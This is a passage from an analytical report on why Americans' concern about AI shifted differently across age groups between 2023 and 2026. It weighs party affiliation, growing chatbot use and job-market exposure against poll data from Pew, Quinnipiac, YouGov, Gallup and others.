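To estimate how much party could explain, suppose that Republicans of every age became 9 points less concerned and Democrats of every age became 5 points more concerned. For each age group:

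predicted change = Republican share × (−9) + Democratic share × 5

The shares for 2025 come from Pew Research Center's *Party Affiliation Fact Sheet (NPORS)*:

| Age group | Republican | Democratic | Predicted change in concern, 2023 to 2025 | Actual change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 43% | 49% | −1.4 points | +5 points |
| 30–49 | 45% | 47% | −1.7 points | 0 points |
| 50–64 | 51% | 42% | −2.5 points | −7 points |
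| 65 and older | 48% | 44% | −2.1 points | −5 points |

Party predicts a gap of only about 1 point between young adults and people aged 50 to 64, because the two groups are politically similar. The actual gap was 12 points. Young adults were more Democratic in 2023 and 2026 than in 2025, but using the party shares from either of those years raises the predicted gap to only about 1.5 points.

This would be true even if the parties had moved much further apart by 2026. Suppose every Democrat was concerned that year and no Republican was. With the 2026 party shares, concern since 2023 would have risen by about 7 points among young adults and fallen by about 6 among people aged 50 to 64. The gap between those changes would be roughly 12 points, about half the actual gap of 25.

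The calculation leaves out people who lean toward neither party, who were 7% to 9% of each age group in 2025. It also assumes that age makes no difference within a party, which may be wrong. If concern among Democrats aged 50 to 64 rose by the average 5 points, an 18-point fall among Republicans of that age would account for the group's whole decline. Older Republicans may have responded to the president more strongly than younger ones, but that wouldn't explain why age mattered. A table of concern by both age and party would show whether age makes a difference within a party, but Anderson and Bishop give results only by party, and McClain and Park only by age.

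McClain and Park's article therefore also doesn't show whether the party trend continued into 2026. Related questions suggest that Democrats are now warier of AI:

- In the Quinnipiac poll in March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.
- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in September.
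- Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* shows that the share with little or no confidence in US companies to use AI responsibly fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans between 2024 and 2026. It rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats.

However, not every survey found that Republicans were still warming to AI. In Gallup's survey, the share of Republicans who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026.

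### New chatbot users

People who use AI often are less concerned about it, so growing use among older people could have kept their concern down. Figures from Gottfried and colleagues partly support this:

| Age group | Used chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Change in use | Change in concern, 2024 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | +11 points | +16 points |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | +20 points | +4 points |
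| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | +17 points | −9 points |
| 65 and older | 12% | 23% | +11 points | 0 points |

Use grew fastest among people aged 30 to 49, who became slightly more concerned. It grew faster among people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell, than among young adults, whose concern rose by 16 points. Among people 65 and older, use grew as much as it did among young adults, but concern did not change.

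Pew also changed its question from whether people had ever used a chatbot, in 2024, to whether they ever use one, in 2026. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have counted as a user in 2024 but might not in 2026. Use may therefore have grown more than the table suggests, especially among young adults, because more of them had tried chatbots early.

Pew's figures for ChatGPT avoid this problem, because the question stayed the same from 2023 to 2025. Over those two years, use grew by 25 points among young adults, 20 among people aged 30 to 49, 12 among those aged 50 to 64, and 6 among those 65 and older. Yet young adults were the only age group whose concern rose, when it should have fallen the most if using AI makes people less concerned.

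The effect is also likely to be small. In 2025, concern differed by 20 points between frequent and infrequent AI users. Even if starting to use chatbots lowered a person's concern by that full amount, a 17-point increase in use would have lowered concern among people aged 50 to 64 by only 3.4 points between 2024 and 2026, compared with the actual fall of 9 points. If the effect were 10 points, the largest that Haslberger and colleagues found in their experiment with ChatGPT, the predicted fall would be 1.7 points.

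### Do older people have less to lose?

Weak junior hiring mainly hurts people looking for a first job. Someone with 20 years of experience has less to fear from it, and a retired person has no job to lose. This could explain why concern rose again among young adults after 2024 but not among older people.

Axios made a similar argument about millennials, who are now in their thirties and forties. In the Harris poll, 33% of them expected AI to harm job opportunities and wages for people like them, compared with 42% of Gen Z, and Axios attributed their relative confidence to being established in their jobs. If that were enough to reassure people, Generation X should have been more confident than millennials, since its members have generally been working for longer, but 39% of them expected harm.

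People in mid-career don't feel especially safe, either. The Annenberg survey of February and March 2026 asked people how worried they were that AI could cost them their job or reduce their hours. The last column leaves out people who weren't working:

| Age group | Worried | Not working | Worried, among workers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–29 | 29% | 13% | 33% |
| 30–49 | 44% | 8% | 48% |
| 50–64 | 28% | 30% | 40% |
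| 65 and older | 8% | 73% | 30% |

People aged 30 to 49 were the most worried. The 15-point difference between them and young adults is larger than the margin of error of about 9 points. Smaller differences between age groups could easily be chance, since only 222 respondents were under 30.

Quinnipiac didn't find more concern among young workers than older ones either. Among people with jobs, 26% of Gen Z were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their job obsolete, compared with 34% of millennials, 25% of Generation X and 35% of baby boomers.

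These questions miss what worries many young people, though. A student may have no job to lose, and a graduate who works in a shop may not expect AI to replace them there but still fear that it will keep them out of an office job. When Quinnipiac asked about job opportunities in general, Gen Z was the most pessimistic generation, with 81% of its adults expecting AI to reduce opportunities, compared with 71% of millennials and about two-thirds of Generation X and baby boomers. YouGov (2026) also found that young adults were more likely than older Americans to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on, but also more likely to think that it would bring economic gains for everyone.

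Older people may therefore have avoided the second rise in concern because they were not about to enter the job market. But this doesn't explain why concern fell among people aged 50 to 64, since having little to lose from a hiring slowdown gave them no reason to become less concerned. It also doesn't explain why people 65 and older were the most concerned age group in June 2026. Most of them don't work, and only 8% worried about their own job or hours, so their concern must be mostly about other things.

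*Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that since 2022 young adults have also grown more pessimistic about whether AI will improve patients' health, which has nothing to do with hiring. Older people's safer position at work may therefore be only part of the reason the age groups moved apart, although fears about first jobs could have made young adults more negative about AI in general.

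### Which explanation fits best?

The reaction to ChatGPT in 2023 fits best, as long as that explanation doesn't depend on concern having risen as far as it could. It explains why concern rose at every age at once, and it allows for a later fall if the scare wore off for some people. The second-best explanation is that older people have less at stake in junior hiring. This could explain why only young adults had another large rise, but the evidence on personal job worries is mixed.

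Party ranks third among the explanations. It predicts the right direction of change for people over 50, but its effect is far too weak to explain the gap between age groups. Growing use of AI ranks last because its effect is probably also small and, between 2023 and 2025, it predicts that concern would fall most in the only age group where it rose.

Party and growing use could still have contributed to the fall in concern among people aged 50 to 64. From 2023 to 2025, party predicts a fall of 2.5 points in that group. The 12-point growth in ChatGPT use predicts another 2.4 if we assume the large 20-point effect. Together they would explain about 5 points of the 7-point fall. But the same calculation predicts a fall of more than 6 points among young adults, whose concern rose by 5. If both effects were that strong, something else must have raised young adults' concern by about 11 points in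 two years.
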